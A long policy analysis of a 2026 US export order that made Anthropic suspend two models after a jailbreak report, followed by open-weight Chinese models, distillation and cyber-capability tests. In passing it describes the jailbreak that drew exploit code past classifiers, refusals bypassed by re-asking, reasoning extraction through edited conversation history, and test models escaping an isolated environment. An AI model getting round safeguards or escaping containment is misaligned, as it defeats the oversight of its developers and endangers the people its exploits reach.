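On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get an individual licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Export law counts anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as a foreign person, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own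 engineers. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. He threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the directive. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, and announced the suspension the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models remained available.

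### The dispute over the trigger

Anthropic and the administration agree that a jailbreak report set off the order, and Anthropic has confirmed that Amazon's researchers wrote the report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's version from David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Two days after the letter, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

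Anthropic describes something much smaller. It says the researchers used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model.

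Anthropic had a strong interest in that result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer against the government. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, tried both the original and repaired safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The government's best remaining argument is that a small gap in the safeguards might lead to a larger one that exposes the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic answers that the reported technique only got requests through at the outer margin of what the classifiers block, where requests are probably harmless.

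Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said the technical assessment was CAISI's job, not his agency's.

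Other explanations for the order also circulated. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised the report with it. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, adds a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and mentions Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. A purely technical judgement should have covered those models too, though neither fact proves a political motive.

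### The exemption and the withdrawal

The government first restored access to Mythos 5, the less guarded model. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, citing "significant progress" in the talks and appropriate safeguards against diversion. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that there were more than 100 of these, all American companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

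On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and customers had Fable 5 back the next day.

| Period in 2026 | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | None | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others |

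In return, Anthropic promised to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

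Anthropic published its own, fuller list of commitments. It will give officials early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, let them test the safeguards before a broad release, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but the classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

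### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

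Each provision seems to lack something the other has. The power over emerging technologies is not limited to particular countries, but it comes with procedural duties. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the department identifies such a technology. The military-intelligence provision lets the department send a private letter immediately, but it concerns particular countries and uses, whereas the order applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Chinese intelligence officer. Kessler told Congress that is-informed letters do not need the formal sign-off from other departments that licence applications do. That answers the complaint about process only if the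 military-intelligence provision can support a worldwide ban on its own. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from foreign intelligence services has a factual basis but knows of no precedent for so broad a requirement on these grounds.

Officials also had to identify what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three possibilities:

| Controlled item | Fit with export law | Who loses access |
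|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Good, because the weights are the technology itself | Foreign employees who handle them, but no ordinary users |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to make or use a controlled item | Foreign users who would receive such answers |
| Any use of the running model | Weak, because BIS has treated remote use of software as a service | Every foreign user |

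The order was, in effect, the broadest of these. If the government wanted only to stop dangerous answers, it needed to show that Anthropic's filters were failing badly enough to justify blocking harmless answers too. The two sides disagreed about whether they were.

BIS's own record is the main obstacle to treating access as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the agency told companies that customers' remote use of software was not an export if they received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. The deemed export rule is similarly limited to the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical access to a technology does not count as receiving it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, applies this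 to Fable 5, whose users never see its weights, architecture or code.

The government's best reply is that rivals can use distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. This copies some of the original's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing it. The Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. BIS expressly leaves object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, out of the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because distillation can be automated and may be much cheaper than reconstructing code. Still, distillation requires a large number of queries, so it could justify limiting how many a foreign customer may send, but it is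 a poor reason to stop someone in Toronto from asking one question.

The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exception for published software. This defence looks weaker, because Anthropic sold access to its model and never distributed the software.

Mayer Brown reads the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that lawmakers think BIS has no power over remote access, which is another argument against the order. The unpassed bill is modest evidence, since Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about an agency's existing powers. In its November rule on rented chips, BIS relied on conditions attached to exported hardware, but it cannot do so when a model runs in an American data centre.

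The government could have chosen a different basis. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule briefly put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration dropped it. A control on weights would not have reached ordinary users anyway. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services for Russia, but it exempts informational materials, which may include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary classification for models above a stated technical threshold, so that other developers would know in advance whether the rule applied to them.

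### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not sue the government, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to cancel the order and signalling that it would seek an injunction against its enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (MLex, 2026) reports the company's argument that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. The company also raised the exemption for informational materials.

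Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, and no judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers, who warned that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat.

A future challenge could end the same way. An order that lasts 18 days is likely to expire before a court reaches the main question, and the developer, which has the most to lose, can usually get its product back faster by negotiating. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS from most ordinary court review of agency decisions, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded the statute or breached the Constitution. The Harvard essay makes arguments of this kind.

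### The June executive order and GPT-5.6

President Trump had set up a gentler procedure ten days before the letter. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models:

1. The government develops a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
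2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get the model early.

The 30 days run before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer than a month. The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. But another clause leaves each department's existing legal powers intact, and Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, used one of those powers, so the order contradicts his letter less directly than it might seem.

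The letter changed what "voluntary" cooperation with the government meant. On 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemption, OpenAI announced that it would initially release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a "small group of trusted partners". The government had asked for the limit after previewing the model, and OpenAI had told officials who the partners were. Ruwitch and Simon reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (2026) that the company had agreed to let the administration screen the model's users. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks.

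OpenAI received no public order and no 90-minute deadline, but it had watched a competitor lose its best product two weeks earlier, and officials were open about the connection. S&P Global reports that when Kessler was asked in July what would make the next developer cooperate, he said BIS could restrict the spread of a model if its developer stayed outside the voluntary process, and that companies now knew this. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'" for this reason.

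### The review by December 2026

The review has become more formal since June, but outsiders still can't see much of it. In early July the government was negotiating release standards with the companies, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). At the end of that month it was still unclear how the review would work or what counted as a frontier model, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, the test metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The tests measure models' hacking ability, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for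 AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the consequences of failing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps in a voluntary scheme. A major developer may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days may be too short to find the dangers.

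Later steps have dealt more with how companies supervise their own systems. On 16 October the NSA and two other agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have signed an AI accord with the White House. Administration officials met them on 3 December and announced dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027.

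BIS has written no general rule on access to models. Its November rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and deals with chips and data centres. A developer that ignores the voluntary review therefore still risks an individual letter, and BIS has published no threshold for when it might send one.

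### Easy to switch off, hard to restrict selectively

A government order takes effect faster on a hosted model than on any other part of the AI supply chain. Anthropic disabled two models worldwide in an evening. The weights had never left servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so there was nothing to recover from customers. By contrast, BIS took well over a year to list Megaspeed, and any chips that had already reached China kept working.

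The order was much harder to carry out as written, because it divided users by nationality. A provider can see a user's email address, payment card and internet address, but the internet address at best indicates location, and none of the three shows whether someone in Chicago is American or Canadian. One company account may serve thousands of employees of many nationalities, and when a customer builds its own product on the API, Anthropic may never learn who the final users are. HSF Kramer reports that after the order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Checking passports for hundreds of millions of people would be slow and intrusive, and would drive some of them to other suppliers.

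The nationality test also worked against its own purpose because, as Rozenshtein observes, it could have locked out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

Lutnick's annex was a practical alternative because it named organisations instead of excluding nationalities. Anthropic could open accounts for about 100 approved customers without investigating anyone else, and the exemption for their foreign employees removed the need to sort staff by nationality. This method suits a specialised security tool but cannot work for a product meant for the general public, so Fable 5 remained off until the government lifted the restriction entirely.

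A ban limited to China and Russia would have been easier to operate and would have matched the military-intelligence provision better. But determined users could have evaded it by routing traffic through another country or opening an account through a front company, and the distillation that Anthropic complains of happened even though it did not offer its models in China. The government therefore had a reason to want a wider restriction, but a wider one mostly affects people who pose no threat.

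### What the order did not reach

The order covered two models from one company. Other models that could do everything in the Amazon report, according to Anthropic's tests, remained on sale, including GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7. Kimi K2.7 comes from China, and a US licence requirement on Anthropic does not apply to it. Users could still get the behaviour that triggered the order by switching models, which can take minutes.

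Mythos 5 is a different case because its strongest abilities were much harder to find elsewhere. Tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, give a rough idea of the gap. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the British AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it on 41 real software flaws. Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target program runs, the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable closed models did so about 20 times on average. On a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. The evaluators had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got those results. Restricting Mythos denied foreign attackers something valuable, but the benefit lasts only as long as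 the gap does.

The order also could not take back anything that users had already received. Between Tuesday and Friday they could save answers, code and descriptions of software flaws, and a laboratory could have collected outputs for distillation. Someone who had stolen the weights could also have kept using them, although nobody has shown that this happened.

Controls on release also do little to prevent accidents inside the developers. In July OpenAI disclosed that some models it was testing with reduced safeguards had broken out of what it believed was an isolated environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Requiring a licence to serve foreign customers would not have prevented this, because no customer was involved. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how companies contain their models.

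### A proven power and a missing law

Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concludes that Washington has reaffirmed its hold on a chokepoint that it can open or close at will. The events support him on access. One letter made a leading commercial product unavailable worldwide, and a rival then staggered its own release on request. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing from Britain, draw the same lesson for American allies, whose companies and government users lost access without notice or contractual remedy. The country that produces a frontier model can now withdraw access to it within days.

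Froman also says the government got there through "ad hoc legal contortions". Both judgements can be true, because the letter took effect on the company long before any court could examine its legal basis. Anthropic, which had called days earlier for a government power to block dangerous releases, objected that there was no transparent process based on technical facts. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, identifies the choice officials would face in such a process. They could restrict a model only when it adds to what an adversary can already do, or restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even one that is available elsewhere.

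Under the first standard, Anthropic's tests would probably have defeated the order on Fable 5, but restrictions on Mythos 5 would have had a good chance of surviving. The second standard is easier to administer and lets officials act before an ability spreads, but it would cover nearly every frontier model. The government applied it to only one company, which is hard to justify under either standard.

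The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would give the Department of Homeland Security explicit power to order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The law would settle who may give such an order, but it might not cover a case like Fable 5, which concerned feared misuse rather than an actual incident.

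Until Congress acts, the power depends partly on the developer's willingness to comply. Anthropic had good reasons to settle because it was preparing to list its shares, had the federal government as a customer, and wanted its product back quickly. A developer with less to lose from a long dispute might go to court, where BIS would have to defend a definition of "export" that its own published opinions contradict.

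## Open-weight models and knowledge that cannot be recalled

Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, released its GLM-5.2 model on 13 June 2026, the day after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign users. Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them, and Lawfare reports that the company advertised the model as borderless. BIS had put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, but the list restricts what people supply to a company, not what they download from it, so it prevented neither the release nor the downloads.

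### Why a published model escapes the law

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it had never published the weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British AI Security Institute (AISI). The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone who holds the weights can often reverse that training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro model refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the researchers got past the refusals by asking again.

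Users value the same permanence. They can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without worrying that the supplier will change or discontinue it. After the order against Anthropic, Woodward and Rogoyski recommended open-weight models to smaller countries as a hedge against losing access to American models.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exempt published material, including unclassified software or technology posted on an open website (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). The exemption doesn't cover certain encryption software or files that a machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the firearms exception in 2020, so it can remove a type of published file from the exemption by regulation. A rule against publishing model weights would face a stronger free-speech challenge, because weights have far more lawful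 uses than a file for making a gun.

The exemption covers only what is already public. BIS could in principle send an American developer an is-informed letter before a model's release, but Chinese companies, which are the leading publishers of open-weight models, develop their weights outside US jurisdiction.

The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but not weights freely available to the public, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) attributes this to the government's assessment at the time of open-weight models' risks and benefits. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, even if its training had used more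 than the threshold of 10^26 operations. That made sense, since controlling a model does little good when a better one is free. But each strong Chinese open-weight release would have freed more American models from control. BIS dropped the rule before this could happen.

### How capable the published models are

The most detailed public measurement of a leading open-weight model is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026. Moonshot had launched the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as a hosted service a week earlier. It later published the weights under a custom licence that lets others run the model on their own hardware, according to TechInformed.

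The evaluators ran two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack, and its score rises as it gets closer to running its own code on the target. The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may process up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

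| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The exact ExploitBench percentages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The first two rows show a large gap, but the last row is weaker evidence. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15 per cent of the time.

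The evaluators tested the American models without their safeguards, which makes sense for judging which country's developers are ahead or what a spy agency could do with stolen weights. But an ordinary criminal would be choosing between closed models that block hacking requests and Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Kimi K3 may be more useful to that person, even though it is the weaker model.

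The evaluators could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access.

AISI measures the lag between open and closed models by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. It used 70 short hacking tasks and the same simulated network:

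| Open-weight model | Lag on short tasks | Lag on the simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months (matches Claude Opus 4.6) | Under 7 months (matches Claude Opus 4.5) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months (matches Claude Opus 4.5) | More than 7 months (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The network results are weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests, and the researchers did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models. The comparison covers only hacking. Rhodium Group's range for Chinese models' general ability, three to fourteen months, is wider than AISI's but consistent with it.

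The lag between open and closed models, measured in months, can suddenly lengthen when the leading models make a large advance. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI does not assume that open models will repeat them on the same schedule. Three months later Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of any target, which suggests that open models had not yet matched those jumps.

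Grogan (2026), however, wrote in March in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open models had already reached frontier performance. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford finding that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed from 8 per cent to 1.7 per cent on some benchmarks. Both claims can be true of everyday work. A test can no longer separate good models once they all answer most of its questions correctly. The hacking tests are hard enough to separate them, but a company that wants a customer-service assistant may never notice the difference.

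Jamison (2026) made a stronger claim in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He suggested that a Chinese model released in June might equal Mythos at cybersecurity. If he meant GLM-5.2, the joint assessment contradicted him nine days later, reporting that the model scored less than a third of the leading American score on ExploitBench.

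### Published methods and falling costs

Even a country that obtained no foreign weights could learn a great deal from published research. DeepSeek has published technical reports on how it trained its V3 model cheaply. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at each step, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with low-precision numbers. Grogan points out that none of these techniques is secret, and that American researchers had developed several of them.

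Grogan puts the training cost of DeepSeek's R1, a model built on V3, at under $6 million, compared with an estimated $60 million to $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The DeepSeek figure matches about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, so it covers only the main training run of V3 and leaves out earlier experiments, staff and the later training that produced R1. Even if the true cost were several times higher, a model at least as capable as GPT-4 had become much cheaper to train in less than two years. A limit on computing power therefore restricts access to a given ability only until better training methods reduce the computing power needed for it below the limit.

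The cost of running a model has fallen even faster. According to Stanford figures cited by Jin and colleagues, the cost of using a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months. Open-weight models also keep improving after release. Jin and colleagues found that in every size class, the best versions adapted by outside developers repeatedly matched or beat the originals, with the largest gains among small models. BIS would need to control thousands of these adapted versions, many made by people who have never dealt with the original developer.

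### Distillation and the effort to stop it

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is most useful in post-training, when a developer refines a model that has already learned general abilities from huge amounts of text. It cannot replace pretraining, the first stage, which needs far more computing power.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents show distillation spreading from university research into ordinary industrial use. Companies are writing software to automate it and employing specialists to prepare training material. Beijing encourages the practice because smaller models are cheaper for factories to run. Distillation is legal and common in other countries too, although American officials regard large, covert campaigns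 as theft of intellectual property.

American companies have defended themselves mainly by technical means. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic said it had disrupted attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. This reasoning, which a model produces before it answers, can teach another model more than the answer alone. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes two of Anthropic's later defences. The company prevents users from altering a conversation's history, which had helped them extract reasoning, and separates its older models more strictly from newer ones.

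The US government has mostly responded to distillation with publicity. In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a warning about industrial-scale distillation, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against outright theft, but made no specific commitments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations the same month. Zhou found that the US government had listed no Chinese developer over distillation by mid-October.

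The technical defences seem to have had some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters. One of Reuters' anonymous sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single insider, and companies may prefer to blame an outside obstacle when training goes badly. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4, a model of 750 billion parameters, on 23 November, and claims that a new design makes it as good as models about three times its size.

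Whether Kimi K3 depended on distillation is also disputed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the model on Fable 5's best answers. Moonshot denies this and credits changes to the model's architecture. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Kimi K3 appeared, so its answers could have contributed only to the last part of training. Moonshot may also have used earlier Claude models.

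If Kimi K3 learned from Claude, that could explain its poor hacking results. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a developer copying Claude's answers would collect good examples of programming and few of attacks. The test results fit this explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had just had less computing power. The explanation matters for policy because, if it is right, a closed developer's safeguards also limit which dangerous abilities spread to open models.

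### The measures that remain

Joe Khawam, a lawyer, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still reduce the risks if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Washington has in fact acted mostly on government purchasing and on chips. Its other ideas remained proposals in early December:

| Measure | Status | Who it affects |
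|---|---|---|
| Removing DeepSeek from civilian federal systems | In force, ordered July 2026 | Federal agencies and their suppliers |
| Bans on DeepSeek on government devices | In force in some agencies and states | Government staff |
| Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 | Data-centre operators and Chinese developers |
| Public disclosure of Chinese AI use | Under discussion | American companies |
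| Removing Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Recommended by two House committee chairmen | Contractors, utilities and similar firms |
| Sanctions or listings over distillation | Threatened | Chinese developers |

On 24 July, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, using a 2018 law on the government's technology supply chain. It made the order public on 19 October. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, but not national security systems, which other officials oversee. Agencies had 60 days to ask for exceptions. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* notes that private individuals and companies can still download and run DeepSeek.

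DHS's main argument is that DeepSeek's app stores what users type on servers in China. That is a good reason to keep officials off the app, but it does not apply to a copy of the weights running on an American server. For those copies, DHS argues only that the model itself might contain malware or security flaws, but the flaws it cites are in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The order also leaves out Kimi, GLM and Alibaba's Qwen, although the security argument would apply to them too.

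US officials have looked for ways to discourage private companies from using Chinese models without banning them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites a July Axios report that they were considering purchasing restrictions and cybersecurity warnings. In November, Reuters reported a plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the plan as a possible "name and shame" campaign. Airbnb, whose customer-service assistant uses Qwen, replied that it runs mostly American models and that approved American providers host the few Chinese ones. *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes a Chinese analyst who says the plan would put politics ahead of companies' commercial judgement.

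On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They want the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen also found that the use of Chinese models is hard to track. For example, the coding company Anysphere built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's, and its customers might not know that.

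A general ban would need a different power from the Entity List. The Commerce Department can prohibit Americans from dealing in information technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used this power to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. But Kaspersky had paying customers and needed to send them regular updates, while a published model works without further contact with its developer. The government would therefore have to pursue American hosting companies and users. It could probably make large companies comply, because their lawyers would insist on it. Individuals would be much harder to police, and a ban would not affect hackers abroad.

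Limits on chips matter most before a model exists. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that limits on remote computing would have a major effect on the long pretraining runs behind new flagship models. People familiar with Moonshot's plans expect the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Paul Triolo, a consultant, thinks Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its chips.

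Limits on chips are much weaker once a developer has published the model. At one byte for each parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 35 H100s. The November rule lets a foreign data centre provide a Chinese company with up to 757 H100s without a licence, enough for about 21 copies, and each copy can answer many users at once. The rule does not count computing power provided to companies based elsewhere, such as in Germany or the United States, so they can run as many copies of a Chinese model as they can afford. China also has enough chips of its own to run many copies.

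Users do not need much money either. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

**American open models.** Garbarino and Moolenaar found that the United States lacks open-weight models that match Chinese ones on price and performance. The Department of Energy has started a Genesis Open Models Initiative for scientific research, and Nvidia and other tech companies argue that American leadership depends on widely used open models. An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would send its users to Chinese models without slowing China. That argument is persuasive for models no stronger than the ones China already publishes, but releasing stronger American models would give everyone abilities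 they could not otherwise get for free, and nobody could take them back. An article in Tech Policy Press therefore argues that any government risk review should cover open-weight models as well as closed ones.

Funding open models could reduce American companies' reliance on Chinese developers, and it would let American developers decide what goes into the training data and which safeguards a model has at release. It would not restore control over how people use the models.

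### What would bring some control back

Beijing could do more to limit future open releases than Washington can. Jamison cites reports that Chinese officials were considering restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. He thinks this would be a mistake that would reduce China's influence. But in July, President Xi Jinping publicly called for more open-source development at a Shanghai conference. If Beijing did restrict its developers, copies already abroad would keep working but gradually fall behind. Software companies would also have more time to fix the flaws those older models can find, because attackers would no longer get a better free model every few months.

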